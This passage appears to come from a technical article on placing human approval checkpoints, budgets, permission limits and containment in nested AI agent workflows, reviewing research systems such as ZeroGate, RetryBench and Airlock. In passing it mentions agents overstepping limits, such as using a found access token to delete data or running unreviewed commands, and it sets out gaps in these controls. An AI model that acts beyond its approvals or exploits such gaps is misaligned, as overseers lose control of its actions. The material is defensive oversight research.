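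Much of the detail disappears when the sub-workflow returns. LangChain's *Subgraphs* explains that if the two workflows keep different data, the developer writes a function that converts the outer workflow's data into inputs for the inner one, then converts the result back. In its basic example, the function copies back a single text field. If the database sub-workflow returned only "change applied", a later reviewer couldn't tell that it had taken four attempts, or that the second had left a half-filled table. The result should list every consequential action the sub-workflow attempted, including those that failed.

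### How an inner request reaches a reviewer

A checkpoint inside a sub-workflow depends on the framework to pass its request to someone outside. In LangGraph, an interrupt reaches the top-level graph however deeply the sub-workflow is nested, provided that the outer graph saves its state. Developers can turn off saving for a sub-workflow to reduce overhead, but LangChain notes that the sub-workflow then can't pause, so it can't include a human checkpoint.

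A sub-workflow's review request may arrive without the surrounding data. LangGraph lets a program inspect a paused sub-workflow's state if the developer added the sub-workflow as a node or called it inside one, but not if an agent calls it through a tool, which is common when agents use other agents. In that case, the request still reaches the top-level workflow, but the reviewer's software can't look up the sub-workflow's state, so the interrupt message must contain everything the reviewer needs.

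According to LangChain, when a node's code calls a sub-workflow that pauses for approval, resuming restarts both the outer node from its beginning and the inner node that asked for approval. Suppose the outer node emails customers about planned maintenance and then calls the database sub-workflow, which requests approval before each of four attempts. The email code runs once at the start and once after each approval, so each customer receives five emails. The developer can avoid this by sending the email from an earlier node.

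A sub-workflow's memory can also cause a checkpoint to be skipped. By default, each call to a sub-workflow in LangGraph starts with fresh data. A developer can instead let data accumulate across calls so that, for example, a research assistant remembers earlier questions. If the sub-workflow records "approved" in that data and skips the review whenever the record exists, approval of the first call would also let the second call skip review. To prevent this, the record has to identify the action that was approved.

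OpenAI's software also passes approval requests from nested agents to the outermost run. According to OpenAI, a developer can require approval both for the call to a nested agent and for the tools that agent uses. The first checkpoint is at the boundary of the sub-workflow and the second is inside it. The reviewer approves the call before the nested agent starts, so they don't yet know which tools it will choose.

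A sample program from OpenAI loops through the pending requests, printing each one's name and then approving it. This demonstrates the mechanism, but a developer who copied the loop unchanged would approve every request from every level of nesting without human review.

### What a sub-workflow must declare

A coverage search could open every sub-workflow and search all the steps inside. This becomes impractical when another team or company maintains the sub-workflow, or when many workflows use it. The search can instead treat the sub-workflow as one step, but its developer then has to declare what that step can do.

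| What to declare | Example for the database sub-workflow |
|---|---|
| Its consequential actions | Changes the live database |
| Whether every internal route to them passes a checkpoint | Yes for the first attempt, no for later attempts |
| The maximum number of times each action can happen per call | 10 |
| What it returns | The final status and every command it ran, including failed ones |

With these declarations, searching the outer graph requires three rules. A sub-workflow without consequential actions counts as a harmless step. A sub-workflow with a checkpoint on every route to its consequential actions, including the routes from one to the next, needs no further checkpoint for coverage. Any other sub-workflow counts as a consequential action itself, so every route to it needs a checkpoint.

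The second rule includes routes between actions to ensure that checkpoints cover loops. For the database change, only a checkpoint inside the sub-workflow can cover the loop, because all the attempts happen within one call to it.

Program analysis uses a similar method. A tool that looks for bugs in a large program can analyze each procedure and write a summary, such as "may change this variable" or "may return an empty value". Wherever the program calls the procedure, the tool uses the summary instead of analyzing the code again. It starts with procedures that call no others and works outward. If procedures call each other in a circle, it recalculates their summaries until they stop changing. When a cautious tool can't tell whether something could happen, it assumes that it could.

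A workflow declaration differs from a procedure summary in two ways. First, an analysis tool derives its summaries from the code, whereas a developer may write a declaration by hand and forget to update it, so a program should generate the declaration where possible. Second, many procedure summaries record only whether an effect can happen, but oversight also requires knowing how many times, because a payment that is harmless once may cause harm if repeated ten times. The framework should enforce the declared maximum during the run, in case the declaration is out of date.

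LangGraph's interface for sub-workflows is narrower. LangChain defines it as the input and output schemas, which describe the format of the data. LangChain recommends sub-workflows partly because a team can then build the parent graph without knowing what is inside them, which makes the work easier to divide. But a sub-workflow that reads a customer record can have the same schemas as one that deletes it. APSIS also found sub-workflows that never receive an input they need, so even the data connections can be wrong.

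### Safe parts that make an unsafe whole

Sub-workflows can be unsafe to combine even when their declarations are accurate. Suppose a payment sub-workflow requires approval for any payment above $500, and its developer has tested this rule thoroughly. If an outer workflow calls it ten times for $450 each, the sub-workflow follows its rule every time, but the run spends $4,500 without a review.

The rule limits each payment but not the total, as with the parallel branches that each paid $400. The table compares four rules for the same ten payments.

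| Rule | Reviews | Money paid before anyone reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Review each payment above $500 | 0 | $4,500 |
| Review when the run's total would exceed $500, counting from the last approval | 5 | $2,250 in all, but never more than $450 at a time |
| Review when the run's total would exceed $500, counting from the start | 9 | $450 |
| Prepare all ten payments and review them together | 1 | $0 |

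Under the second rule, the reviewer sees every second payment before it happens and the one before it only afterward. The last of the three rules that trigger reviews requires the fewest reviews and is the safest, but it only works if the outer workflow has the details of all ten payments in advance. If later payments depend on the results of earlier ones, the developer has to choose one of the two running totals.

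Retry limits multiply across nested sub-workflows, as they do across nested loops. Suppose an outer workflow calls a sub-workflow, which calls another, which runs a step, and each of the three levels allows three attempts at whatever is directly below it. The step can then run up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times, although no single limit exceeds three. If each level instead allows three retries after the first attempt, the maximum is 4³ = 64.

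The maximum number of attempts matters most when a failure is permanent. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the step takes two attempts on average and reaches a tenth in 0.2% of runs. If the step fails because the agent lacks a permission, every run makes all 27 attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing harm, the risk is about 3% over the three attempts that the developer of the innermost sub-workflow planned for, and about 24% over 27 attempts.

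An outer retry also repeats actions that succeeded. Suppose the innermost step sends a receipt, and the sub-workflow around it makes a payment before each call to that step. If the email server is down, the agent attempts the receipt 27 times and makes the payment nine times. Payment services often accept an identifier that prevents duplicates, but this works only if the identifier stays the same across retries. A sub-workflow that generates a new identifier on each call would still pay nine times.

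### Budgets for the whole run

Some counters must cover the whole run: money spent, records deleted, messages sent outside the company, and attempts at each consequential action. A counter inside a sub-workflow resets to zero on every call if each call starts with fresh data, as in LangGraph's default mode. It is better to keep the counter in the service that carries out the action, as long as every call to that service includes the run's identifier.

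*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, limits a child's budget to what remains of its parent's. When children run one after another, this rule is enough if the parent subtracts what each child spends. When they run in parallel, the developer also has to prevent the parent from allocating the same money twice. If $1,000 remains and three children each receive a budget of $1,000, every child satisfies the rule when it starts, but together they can spend $3,000.

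There are two ways to keep child workflows from overspending the run's budget. The parent can divide the money among them, which is simple but inflexible. If ten children get $100 each, none can make a $450 payment, even if the other nine spend nothing. Alternatively, the children can draw on a shared counter. The service then has to reserve the money before each payment, in a single operation that no other payment can interrupt. Otherwise, two children could both read that $500 remains and each pay $450, overspending the budget by $400.

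A budget for each run doesn't limit the total if one user or agent can start many runs. Ten runs could each stay within budget by paying $450, yet together pay $4,500. For payments, the company may also need a daily limit for each supplier.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Permissions limit what kinds of things a sub-workflow can do, while budgets limit how much it can do. Under permission narrowing, a child's permissions can't exceed its parent's. If the maintenance agent may read the customer database but not change it, no sub-workflow it calls can change it either, even if the sub-workflow has the code to do so.

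*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes EdgeCitadel, a platform for agents on home servers, laptops and phones, as a tree of tasks. When one task starts another, the child receives only permissions that its parent holds and that an administrator has listed for the child's agent. Each permission pairs a type of effect, such as a file write or a device command, with a specific target. Suppose the parent may email customers and issue refunds, and the administrator's list lets the child agent email customers and delete files. The child can then only email customers.

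A service on each machine enforces these limits, rather than the agents themselves. It holds the credentials, refuses to start tasks outside the permitted scope, and ends tasks that exceed their deadline or quota. An agent that ignored its instructions would still have to go through this service. The service also closes the kind of hidden route that led to the PocketOS deletion, at least for the actions it controls.

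*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires each agent's permissions in a delegation chain to be a subset of the previous agent's. An attacker who takes over the third agent can therefore use only permissions that all three agents have, and delegating further can never add any. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* limits how long permissions last, requiring a child's permission to expire no later than its parent's.

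Other restrictions can apply to delegation itself. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes an authorization system for agents that can limit delegation to a fixed number of steps or require authorization from several parties, such as two out of three. If those parties are people who decide while the run waits, requiring their authorization creates a checkpoint on the transfer of authority.

A limit on depth doesn't limit the total work. EdgeCitadel has a maximum depth of five delegations, a 90-second timeout and a limit of five open requests at once, according to an earlier paper on the platform (Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi, 2026, in *Poster*). If the last limit applies to each agent separately, there could still be 5⁵ = 3,125 open requests at the deepest level. The platform also looks for agents that send a task back and forth by comparing fingerprints of the first 200 characters of each message.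 Rewording the opening would change the fingerprint, so the depth limit and timeout are a necessary backup.

Under strict narrowing, an outer workflow can pass on only the permissions it has, so it needs every permission that any sub-workflow below it will use. A coordinating agent that never touches the database would need permission to change it if one of its sub-workflows does. One solution is to separate the right to pass on a permission from the right to use it. The opposite problem is that an agent may be able to use a permission well without being able to judge who else should have it. For this, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes additional permissions that govern what each agent may grant.

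Narrowing permissions also doesn't stop permitted actions from adding up to harm. All ten payments of $450 are within the permissions of both the payment sub-workflow and its caller. Errors can also spread through permitted actions. In a smart-home test by Zhan and colleagues, one corrupted entry in a planner's schedule led an assistant to send wrong commands to a lamp it was allowed to control. Tomašev and colleagues point out that someone can split a harmful goal into tasks that each look harmless, so that the purpose shows only when the results are combined. An agent that sees only one task can't be expected to recognize that purpose, which is a reason to keep at least one review at a level where someone can see the whole run.

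### Responsibility along a chain of agents

When agents delegate to each other, the person at the top may have no direct view of the agent that acts. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a chain in which agent A delegates a task to B, which delegates part of it to C. A may have no agreement with C, and B may not want to reveal who C is. They propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report. A then checks B's own work and confirms from the report that B has checked C's.

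The example report gives the subtask's status, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. A signature proves who wrote the report and that nobody has altered it, but not that B checked C's work well. Suppose 10% of C's results are wrong and B misses 20% of the wrong ones. A then receives a wrong result with a valid signature in 2% of cases, and verifying the signature catches none of them. Under the proposal, a trusted third party would certify B's checking process. A could also recheck a random sample of C's work, if B's agreements allow it.

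A quality score also omits which consequential actions C took and who approved them, the facts a reviewer most needs for oversight. The signed report would be more useful if it included the same list of actions that a sub-workflow should return.

The framework assigns responsibility along the same chain. B answers to A for everything it agreed to do, including C's part, and can then seek compensation from C. This works between companies with contracts, but the steps inside one company's workflow have no contracts with each other, so the company has to name a person responsible for each sub-workflow.

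For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", fixed points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human user for renewed authority. Only stopping to ask is a checkpoint. Accepting liability settles who is liable for damage but doesn't prevent it, so it is a poor choice before an irreversible action. They also call for stricter firebreaks on irreversible tasks, and for stopping or involving a person when such a task fails.

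Developers can apply another of the proposal's rules without contracts or signatures. An agent should delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely, and should otherwise split the task into parts that can be verified this way. Splitting makes each part easier to review, but it increases the number of parts, and correct parts can still fit together badly. The framework is conceptual, and the proposal includes no tests of it.

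### A verifier for each level

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) presents a design with three checks, one of which covers how the parts fit together. This check comes from the V-model, a software engineering method that pairs each design stage with a test of the same scope.

| Level of specification | Paired verifier | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements: what the user wants | Acceptance | Whether the final answer meets the request |
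| Decomposition: the subtasks and the data that passes between them | Integration | Whether the subtasks' results fit together |
| Step: one tool, one input and one expected type of result | Unit | Whether the step returned what the agent asked for |

Each verifier first runs fixed tests in ordinary code, such as checking whether an answer is empty or has the wrong type. A model then judges the work only if it passes those tests and the question requires a model's judgment. Rejected work goes back to the level where the fault arose. For example, if several program edits each pass their own tests but together break the program, the agent revises the plan instead of the last edit.

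Each level of VReAct allows a limited number of rejections. When a level reaches its limit, the run stops and reports which level failed and why, such as a unit failure because the second edit could not be applied. A workflow that uses VReAct as a sub-workflow therefore receives either an accepted answer or a specific reason for the failure. It can retry after a temporary problem with a step, or call a person when the plan itself doesn't work. The outer workflow still needs its own limit on retries, because each new call could reset the number of rejections allowed.

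Afoud and Wu tested part of the design on five questions from the MuSiQue question set. Each question required a chain of four facts, which the agent had to find among 20 paragraphs. The pilot used a model with 8 billion parameters and compared five versions of the agent in 47 runs.

| Version of the agent | Runs | Correct answers | Stopped without an answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
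| No checks, with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed tests | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed tests, with a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Fixed tests and model judges, with a planner | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Without checks, the agent never finished on its own. Half of those runs ended at a 12-step limit. The researchers removed the limit for the other half, and the agent kept calling the same tool until the model's provider refused further requests. The fixed tests rejected 24 results, and in eight of those cases the agent then produced a different answer that passed. The model judges rejected three results, and in one of those cases the agent then produced a different answer that passed.

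The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. For the version with fixed tests alone, the second round reproduced the first exactly, so "eight of ten" means four of five questions. All three versions with tests also had extra loop controls, so the pilot can't show how much of the improvement came from verification. One of these controls refused to repeat an identical action, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that it alone might have prevented the endless loops. The pilot also can't show whether the verifiers would catch a wrong final answer, because no version gave one.

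The planner's poor results are most relevant to nesting because the planner divided each question into subtasks. Among the versions with tests, the agent answered correctly in 1 of 12 runs that followed a plan and in 12 of 15 that didn't. This was partly because the subtasks shared a step limit and partly because an early mistake carried through to the end.

In one run, the second subtask returned a person's name, but the third was written to receive a region. The name passed the unit tests because it was the right type of answer for the second subtask and appeared in the retrieved text. An integration test could have rejected it by comparing what the second subtask returned with what the third needed. The pilot had no integration verifier because the researchers considered question answering a poor setting for one. They plan to build one for programming tasks, but it is not yet known whether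 it would catch enough of these errors to be worth using.

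## What an approval or a rejection covers

In the maintenance agent, a reviewer can approve the database change once, before the sub-workflow starts, and the agent may then attempt the change four times. Whether the approval covers all four attempts depends on its scope, meaning the exact actions, inputs, iterations and period it applies to.

The narrowest approval covers one exact action, such as a $450 payment to a named supplier for a specific invoice. A wider one covers a class of actions, such as refunds of up to $60. A reviewer can also approve a plan before the agent has worked out its steps in detail, or approve everything the agent does during a set period. The table gives a cautious rule for each.

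| What the reviewer approves | If an input changes | In a new iteration | On another branch | After a return to saved state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exact action | Needs a new approval | Needs a new approval | Needs a new approval | Doesn't permit the action a second time |
| A class of actions | Holds if the action still belongs to the class | Holds until the count or total runs out | Holds only if the branches share one count | Holds, minus everything the agent has already done |
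| A plan | Holds only if the plan allowed for the change | Holds only if the plan included retries | Holds only for branches in the plan | Holds for steps that haven't happened, if the facts behind them are unchanged |
| Everything for a period | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds until the original end time |

With exact approvals, even a change that looks harmless needs another review. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a refund agent that may pay back up to 60 units on an order. An approval for exactly 40 doesn't permit a refund of 30, although 30 is also within the limit. A class approval would permit both, but Wang notes that it would need an explicit rule for what belongs to the class, a policy on who may pass the approval on, and a shared count of what the agent has already used.

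An approval that covers a period of time does not limit the number of actions. If a reviewer allows database changes for an hour and each attempt takes 30 seconds, the agent can make 120 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 70%. Such an approval therefore also needs a cap on the number of actions.

### Approving the plan for a database change

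The checkpoint before the database sub-workflow takes less reviewer time than one before every attempt, but the reviewer approves a plan, not the command the agent runs. Suppose the plan is to add a column to the customer table. The first attempt fails because an old index is in the way, so on the second attempt the agent deletes the index without the reviewer seeing that step, then adds the column.

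A review before the sub-workflow averts the 80 units of loss estimated earlier only if the reviewer can judge everything the agent will run. If harmful commands are equally likely in each of four attempts and the reviewer sees only the first, the review averts 20 units.

A developer can get much of the benefit of reviewing every attempt with fewer reviews. The workflow stores the approved command, uses ordinary code to compare each later command with it, and sends a command back to the reviewer only if it has changed. If half of the 300 retries per 1,000 requests repeat the command unchanged, this takes 250 reviews instead of 400.

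The code also has to check the state of the database, because a command that was safe on an intact table may do damage on a half-changed one. Alternatively, the reviewer can approve the plan with limits that code enforces, such as "only this table, no deletions, at most five attempts". The approval then covers any action within those limits, and the agent must ask again before going outside them.

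### A one-use approval for an exact action

ZeroGate is designed for approvals at the narrow end of the table. An approval service signs a short-lived pass for a single request. The pass contains a fingerprint of the request, a code calculated from its details that changes if any of them does. For a file upload, the details include the destination, the file's length and a fingerprint of its contents. The pass also records who may use it, when it expires, which version of the policy applied, and a nonce, which is a single-use identifier.

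Just before the upload, a trusted component describes the request it is about to send, and a gate compares this description with the pass. If they match, the gate uses one database transaction to mark the nonce as used and store a receipt, so a crash can't leave one without the other. The request goes out only after this transaction commits.

Wang tested ten situations, once each. The gate refused a changed file, an expired pass and an invalid signature. When the policy had changed since the approval, the gate required a new review. When eight processes tried to use the same pass at once, one succeeded, and when eight different passes shared a quota of three, three succeeded.

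A larger test shows why matching the exact action isn't enough. It used 1,360 requests that the gate should not allow, all variations on 68 scenarios. The full check allowed none. A check that compared only the exact action allowed 1,200, because it didn't detect problems such as an expired or already used approval. A check of only the operation and its target allowed 1,300. Wang wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, so the counts show what each check misses but don't measure how often such requests occur in practice.

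Wang also made 4,800 real uploads to Microsoft's Azure cloud to compare passes obtained in advance with passes requested at the last moment. An automated policy issued all the passes, so the times don't include human review. With up to 32 uploads in progress at once, obtaining the pass in advance cut the 95th-percentile time for the final step from 334 to 10 milliseconds. But it raised the average total upload time from 0.5 to 2.0 seconds, because each pass waited for the rest of its batch. The longer an approval goes unused, the more likely the facts it was based on have changed.

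ZeroGate detects such changes only if they reach the gate's own stored copy of the policy and facts. If somebody withdraws a permission elsewhere, the gate can keep accepting passes that rely on it. Two gates with separate databases would each accept a copy of the same pass. The component that sends the requests holds a credential it could use to forge a receipt, so the agent must not control that component. If somebody restores the gate's database to a copy made before an upload, the pass for that upload works again.

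### Why saved state must not contain the record of approvals

An agent that returns to saved state can cause the last of these problems without any attacker. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves its state, the school approves one purchase, and the agent authorizes payment to supplier R. The agent then returns to the saved state to compare supplier L with R, and merges that branch into the current run.

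The saved state dates from before the approval and the payment. If the software uses only that state, it may ask the school to approve the purchase again. Worse, it may continue with L even though it has already authorized payment to R. Restoring the agent's files doesn't undo either decision.

The record of approvals therefore has to stay outside the saved state, in an append-only log that the agent can't change. When the restored run reaches the approval step again, the software reuses the earlier approval. The run can then continue, but the school has still approved only one purchase.

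The log also has to link each step to the action it refers to. Returning to a saved state or splitting a run creates copies of steps. Without these links, the software can't determine whether a copied step called "approve purchase" refers to the purchase the school approved or to another one. Zheng and colleagues prove that two runs can have the same steps, actions and approvals but need opposite decisions because the links between them differ.

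### Checking a change to a run

Zheng and colleagues also present a checker that decides whether an agent may split a run into branches, return to saved state or merge branches. It works in four stages:

1. It builds the workflow that would result from the change, and uses the log to determine which outcomes the task must still be able to reach.
2. It lists every order of steps that leads to one of these outcomes, and removes the orders that would break the rules, given what has already happened.
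3. It removes any order that would at some point leave a still-possible outcome with no permitted way to finish. Each removal can create new cases of this kind, so the checker repeats the stage until nothing changes.
4. If no order is left, it rejects the change and returns a proof that no safe way exists. Otherwise, the remaining orders are exactly those that the software may allow.

Because of the first stage, a change can be unsafe even if it only removes options. Suppose the school's task requires that both suppliers remain available. Even if every step towards buying from L obeys the rules, the agent can drop R only if the purchase from R is complete or the school agrees to give it up.

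The third stage catches plans that are acceptable separately but not together. For example, a company's normal software release requires approval before deployment, while an emergency release allows deployment first and a report afterward. If one workflow must support both and they share the same deployment step, the checker rejects the workflow. Deploying first would violate the order permitted for a normal release, but forbidding it would rule out the emergency release. Approving each plan in its own branch would not reveal this conflict. A developer could probably resolve it by having the workflow record which kind of release it is before either plan begins.

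The checker's decision applies only to the log it examined. If any tool call goes through before the change takes effect, the software discards the decision and checks again. The same precaution makes sense for human approvals that depend on the state of a run.

The researchers verified the core of the method in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and the checker passed all 19 tests written for it. The checker took at most 53 milliseconds to accept a change when there were 2 to 128 possible outcomes. The time depends heavily on how many steps can run in any order. Six such steps have 720 possible orders, and checking them took about 50 milliseconds. Ten steps have more than 3.6 million orders, which would take about four minutes if the time grew in proportion.

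The guarantee also requires that every tool call pass through the trusted software and that the developer has registered the workflow's steps and the actions they refer to. If an agent makes up steps as it goes, each one would have to be registered before the agent could use it. The tests cover only the checker, so they don't show how often real agents request unsafe changes.

### When an approved action times out

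An approval for one payment should lead to one payment, but the agent can't always tell whether the payment has happened. When a call times out, the service may have failed before doing anything, it may still be working, or it may have finished without the result being visible yet. If the agent looks up the payment and finds nothing, all three remain possible. Repeating the call then pays twice unless the service failed before doing anything.

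*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the agent has reliable evidence that the first attempt ended without any effect and can't take effect later. The second is that the service guarantees it will perform requests with the same idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request, only once. In that case, the agent must reuse the original key with the same request, and the service must still have the key on record.

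The test has a model make one decision after a timeout, then scores whether a retry was justified, how many times the action happened in the end, and whether the agent completed the task. It applies the same decision to all three possible situations, so an agent gets no credit for guessing correctly. The models made 1,728 decisions about four simulated software tasks, such as creating a release or posting a review comment.

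In 960 of the decisions, the instructions explained the service's guarantee and gave the original key. Most versions also displayed a second key that would not prevent a duplicate. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, responded to different descriptions of this second key.

| Description of the second key | Reused the original key | Retried without protection | Left the task unresolved |
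|---|---|---|---|
| No second key shown | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reused the original key in all 40 decisions under every description. With three more phrasings of each type, Luna reused the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the text called the second key a recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when the description was neutral. The word "recovery" may have suggested that the agent should use the second key, so a tool's description can mislead a model even when the rules are correct and complete.

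Each of the 11 unprotected retries succeeds if the first attempt failed but creates a duplicate in the other two situations. A test that simulated only failed first attempts would count all 11 as successes, which is why the test doesn't score only the result.

In the other 768 decisions, the models were given no key and little explanation of what a failed lookup meant. GPT-5.6 Terra retried in 93% of them and the older GPT-5.4 in 76%, although no retry met either condition. Both retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. Liu and colleagues don't call these retries mistakes, because the instructions, like many real tools, didn't state the risk.

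The experiments used only four tasks and phrasings that the researchers chose, and the models ran with reasoning turned off. A good result on one decision doesn't guarantee good behavior over a whole task. Liu and colleagues report that in an earlier study called Limbo, agents could take many steps after a call that took effect late. GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the action in 65% of these cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%, but none of 432 repeated calls that kept the original key caused a duplicate.

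This is a reason not to let the model choose the key. The workflow can create the key when the reviewer approves the action, store it outside the model's context, and attach it to every retry. The approval then covers one effect, even if it takes several calls. Once the service no longer has the key on record, the workflow has to get reliable evidence of what happened or ask a person before retrying.

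In one of Wang's tests, a process crashed after the gate had accepted a one-use pass but before the upload began. The gate wouldn't accept the pass again, so the test program had to send the saved original request. This was safe because the storage service wouldn't overwrite an existing file, so at most one upload could succeed. Resending a payment request would need an equivalent guarantee from the payment service.

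### What a late rejection has to reach

If the workflow waited for the review, no later step has used the rejected work, so the agent can discard or repair it. A rejection can also arrive late, if a system such as Sherlock let later steps run before a check finished, or if a reviewer finds an error in a result that several agents have already read. The developer then needs to know which steps used the result, which of their effects the workflow can undo, and which need a compensating action, a new action that counteracts the old one.

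| What happened after an agent used the rejected result | Response |
|---|---|
| It wrote a draft or changed a private copy | Discard the work |
| It prepared an action that hasn't run | Cancel the action |
| A reviewer approved work based on the result | Withdraw the approval and review the corrected work |
| It changed a record, and nobody has used the new version | Restore the old version |
| It paid a supplier or emailed a customer | Request a refund or send a correction |
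| It sent private data to an outsider | Limit further harm, since nobody can take the data back |

The third row is easy to overlook. If a reviewer approves a database change because another worker reported that the tests passed, and that report turns out to be wrong, the approval no longer has a basis. To find such approvals, the workflow has to record what the reviewer saw as well as the decision.

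Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem used compensating actions in their 1987 proposal for the saga, a long task divided into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ that each take effect separately. The developer supplies compensating steps *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If the task fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ back to *C*₁. If the school rejects the purchase after the agent has reserved a laptop and paid for it, the agent requests a refund and then cancels the reservation.

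Compensation doesn't necessarily restore the earlier situation. The supplier may keep a cancellation fee, and another customer may have missed out on the laptop while it was reserved. A customer who receives a correction has still read the first email and may have acted on it.

A compensating action is often a consequential action too. A refund can go to the wrong account, and a retried refund can be paid twice. A reviewer can approve the payment and its refund together, so the workflow doesn't have to wait for permission to limit the damage. The approval should state when the refund may happen, and the refund needs its own idempotency key.

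Compensation can also fail. If a workflow needs three compensating actions and each has an independent 95% chance of working, all three will work only about 86% of the time, so the workflow needs a way to send the remaining cases to a person. A step without adequate compensation should come as late as possible in the task, with a checkpoint directly before it.

### Tracing who read a bad result

The workflow has to find the affected steps before anyone can undo or compensate for them. Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to do this while the agents are still running. Its software on each machine records which agent read which result, including results that agents pass on through shared memory. These records form a second graph, which shows where information went during the run.

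When an alert identifies a bad result, Airlock marks every agent that read it. It then marks agents that read something from an affected agent, but only if they read it after that agent became affected. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, Airlock treats them all as used, which can stop healthy work but avoids missing a route by which the bad result spread. If the alert reports only a symptom, such as a wrong device command, Airlock first follows the graph backward to a short list of possible causes.

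Airlock offers two responses. Full quarantine pauses every affected agent and holds its results and pending actions. The second response tries to preserve more work by using a minimum cut, the calculation that also finds the least burdensome set of checkpoints. It applies the cut to a graph of the work in progress and the actions that work could lead to. The cut separates the affected agents from the actions that need protection, with the smallest estimated loss of healthy work.

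To make the cut, Airlock pauses tasks, holds messages or withdraws permissions. If each measure affects a single agent or target and any overlapping measures are nested, one flow calculation finds the best set of measures. If withdrawing one credential would affect several agents, the problem becomes NP-hard in general, and Airlock uses a slower exact method.

The agents keep working during the calculation, so Airlock counts a measure only if it should take effect before the action it is meant to stop. By default, it allows 450 milliseconds for a measure to take effect, so it would not rely on a hold to stop an action due in 300 milliseconds. In the main tests, the 99th-percentile delay for commands to the busiest machine reached 2.3 seconds. Airlock therefore places temporary holds more widely where time is short. It removes them only after every machine involved has confirmed the measures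 and the central coordinator has caught up with its records.

### Stopping only the affected work

In the smart-home test with the corrupted schedule, the assistant controlled a lamp and answered users' questions, while a separate automation agent controlled two other devices without using the schedule. The table shows the average results over five runs after an alert 15 seconds into the assistant's work.

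| Response to the alert | Wrong lamp commands | Answers affected by the bad schedule | Automation commands completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule late had no effect because the assistant had already read it. Stopping the whole team protected the lamp but also stopped the assistant, and full quarantine had the same result here. The minimum cut removed only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so the assistant could keep answering.

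None of those answers were correct, so the advantage is smaller than it seems. The researchers had classified replies to users as harmless, so the cut did not need to stop them. If users might act on the answers, the developer should mark them as actions that need protection. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, simply blocking the source worked best. It kept all 45 answers correct, compared with an average of 9 under either Airlock response.

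The minimum cut did better in a second test, where language models prepared meeting rooms from a calendar with one corrupted booking. When the error entered through the main planner, full quarantine left all six users' questions unanswered. The minimum cut kept the assistant running, and the assistant answered five of the six correctly. Neither method let a wrong lamp command or room announcement through after the alert.

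Zhan and colleagues also compared Airlock with the controls built into LangGraph and A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents. The table shows how often each response stopped all faulty actions after the alert, and how much healthy work it typically kept without redoing it.

| Response | Runs without a faulty action after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
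| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to saved state and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Returning to saved state eventually completed the healthy work, but it repeated 25 external actions. Repeating an action hardly matters for a lamp, but it would for payments. The difference between Airlock's two responses was not statistically significant in these runs. The cut preserved clearly more work only when faulty agents kept starting new tasks (100% compared with 54%).

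All of these results start after an alert has fired. In the comparisons, the researchers triggered the alert themselves and identified the true source. Airlock can detect some faults on its own, such as an agent exceeding its permissions or time limit, but a plausible wrong booking exceeds neither. A reviewer's rejection could serve as the alert if the reviewer identifies the right result.

Airlock also assumes that every message and action passes through its software and that agents don't try to evade it. An agent that found an access token on a machine, as in the PocketOS deletion, could act without leaving a record. Containment also depends on the central coordinator keeping up. In a stress test with 63 agents at 63 simulated sites, the coordinator's records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided faulty actions after the alert. Even when containment works, it affects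 only later actions. In the smart-home test without containment, about seven wrong lamp commands had typically gone through before the late alert, and Airlock has no way to reverse them.

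## Workflows that the agent builds or changes while it runs

A coverage search needs a graph, and some agents don't have a complete one until after a run starts. Yue and colleagues sort workflows by when their structure is fixed. Their tables of representative methods contain 11 that fix the graph before deployment, 12 that select or generate one for each request before the run starts, and 11 that can change it during the run. These are research methods for improving workflows, so the counts don't show what companies use. An agent can also run without a declared graph, with the model choosing each tool call after seeing the result of the last one.

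| Case | What a developer can guarantee | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph | Path coverage and cycle coverage in every run that follows the graph | Nothing |
| Graph generated before the run | The same coverage, if a program searches each new graph before it starts | Visit counts from old runs, and so reliable estimates of review load |
| Graph changed during the run | Coverage until the next change | Every result calculated from the old graph |
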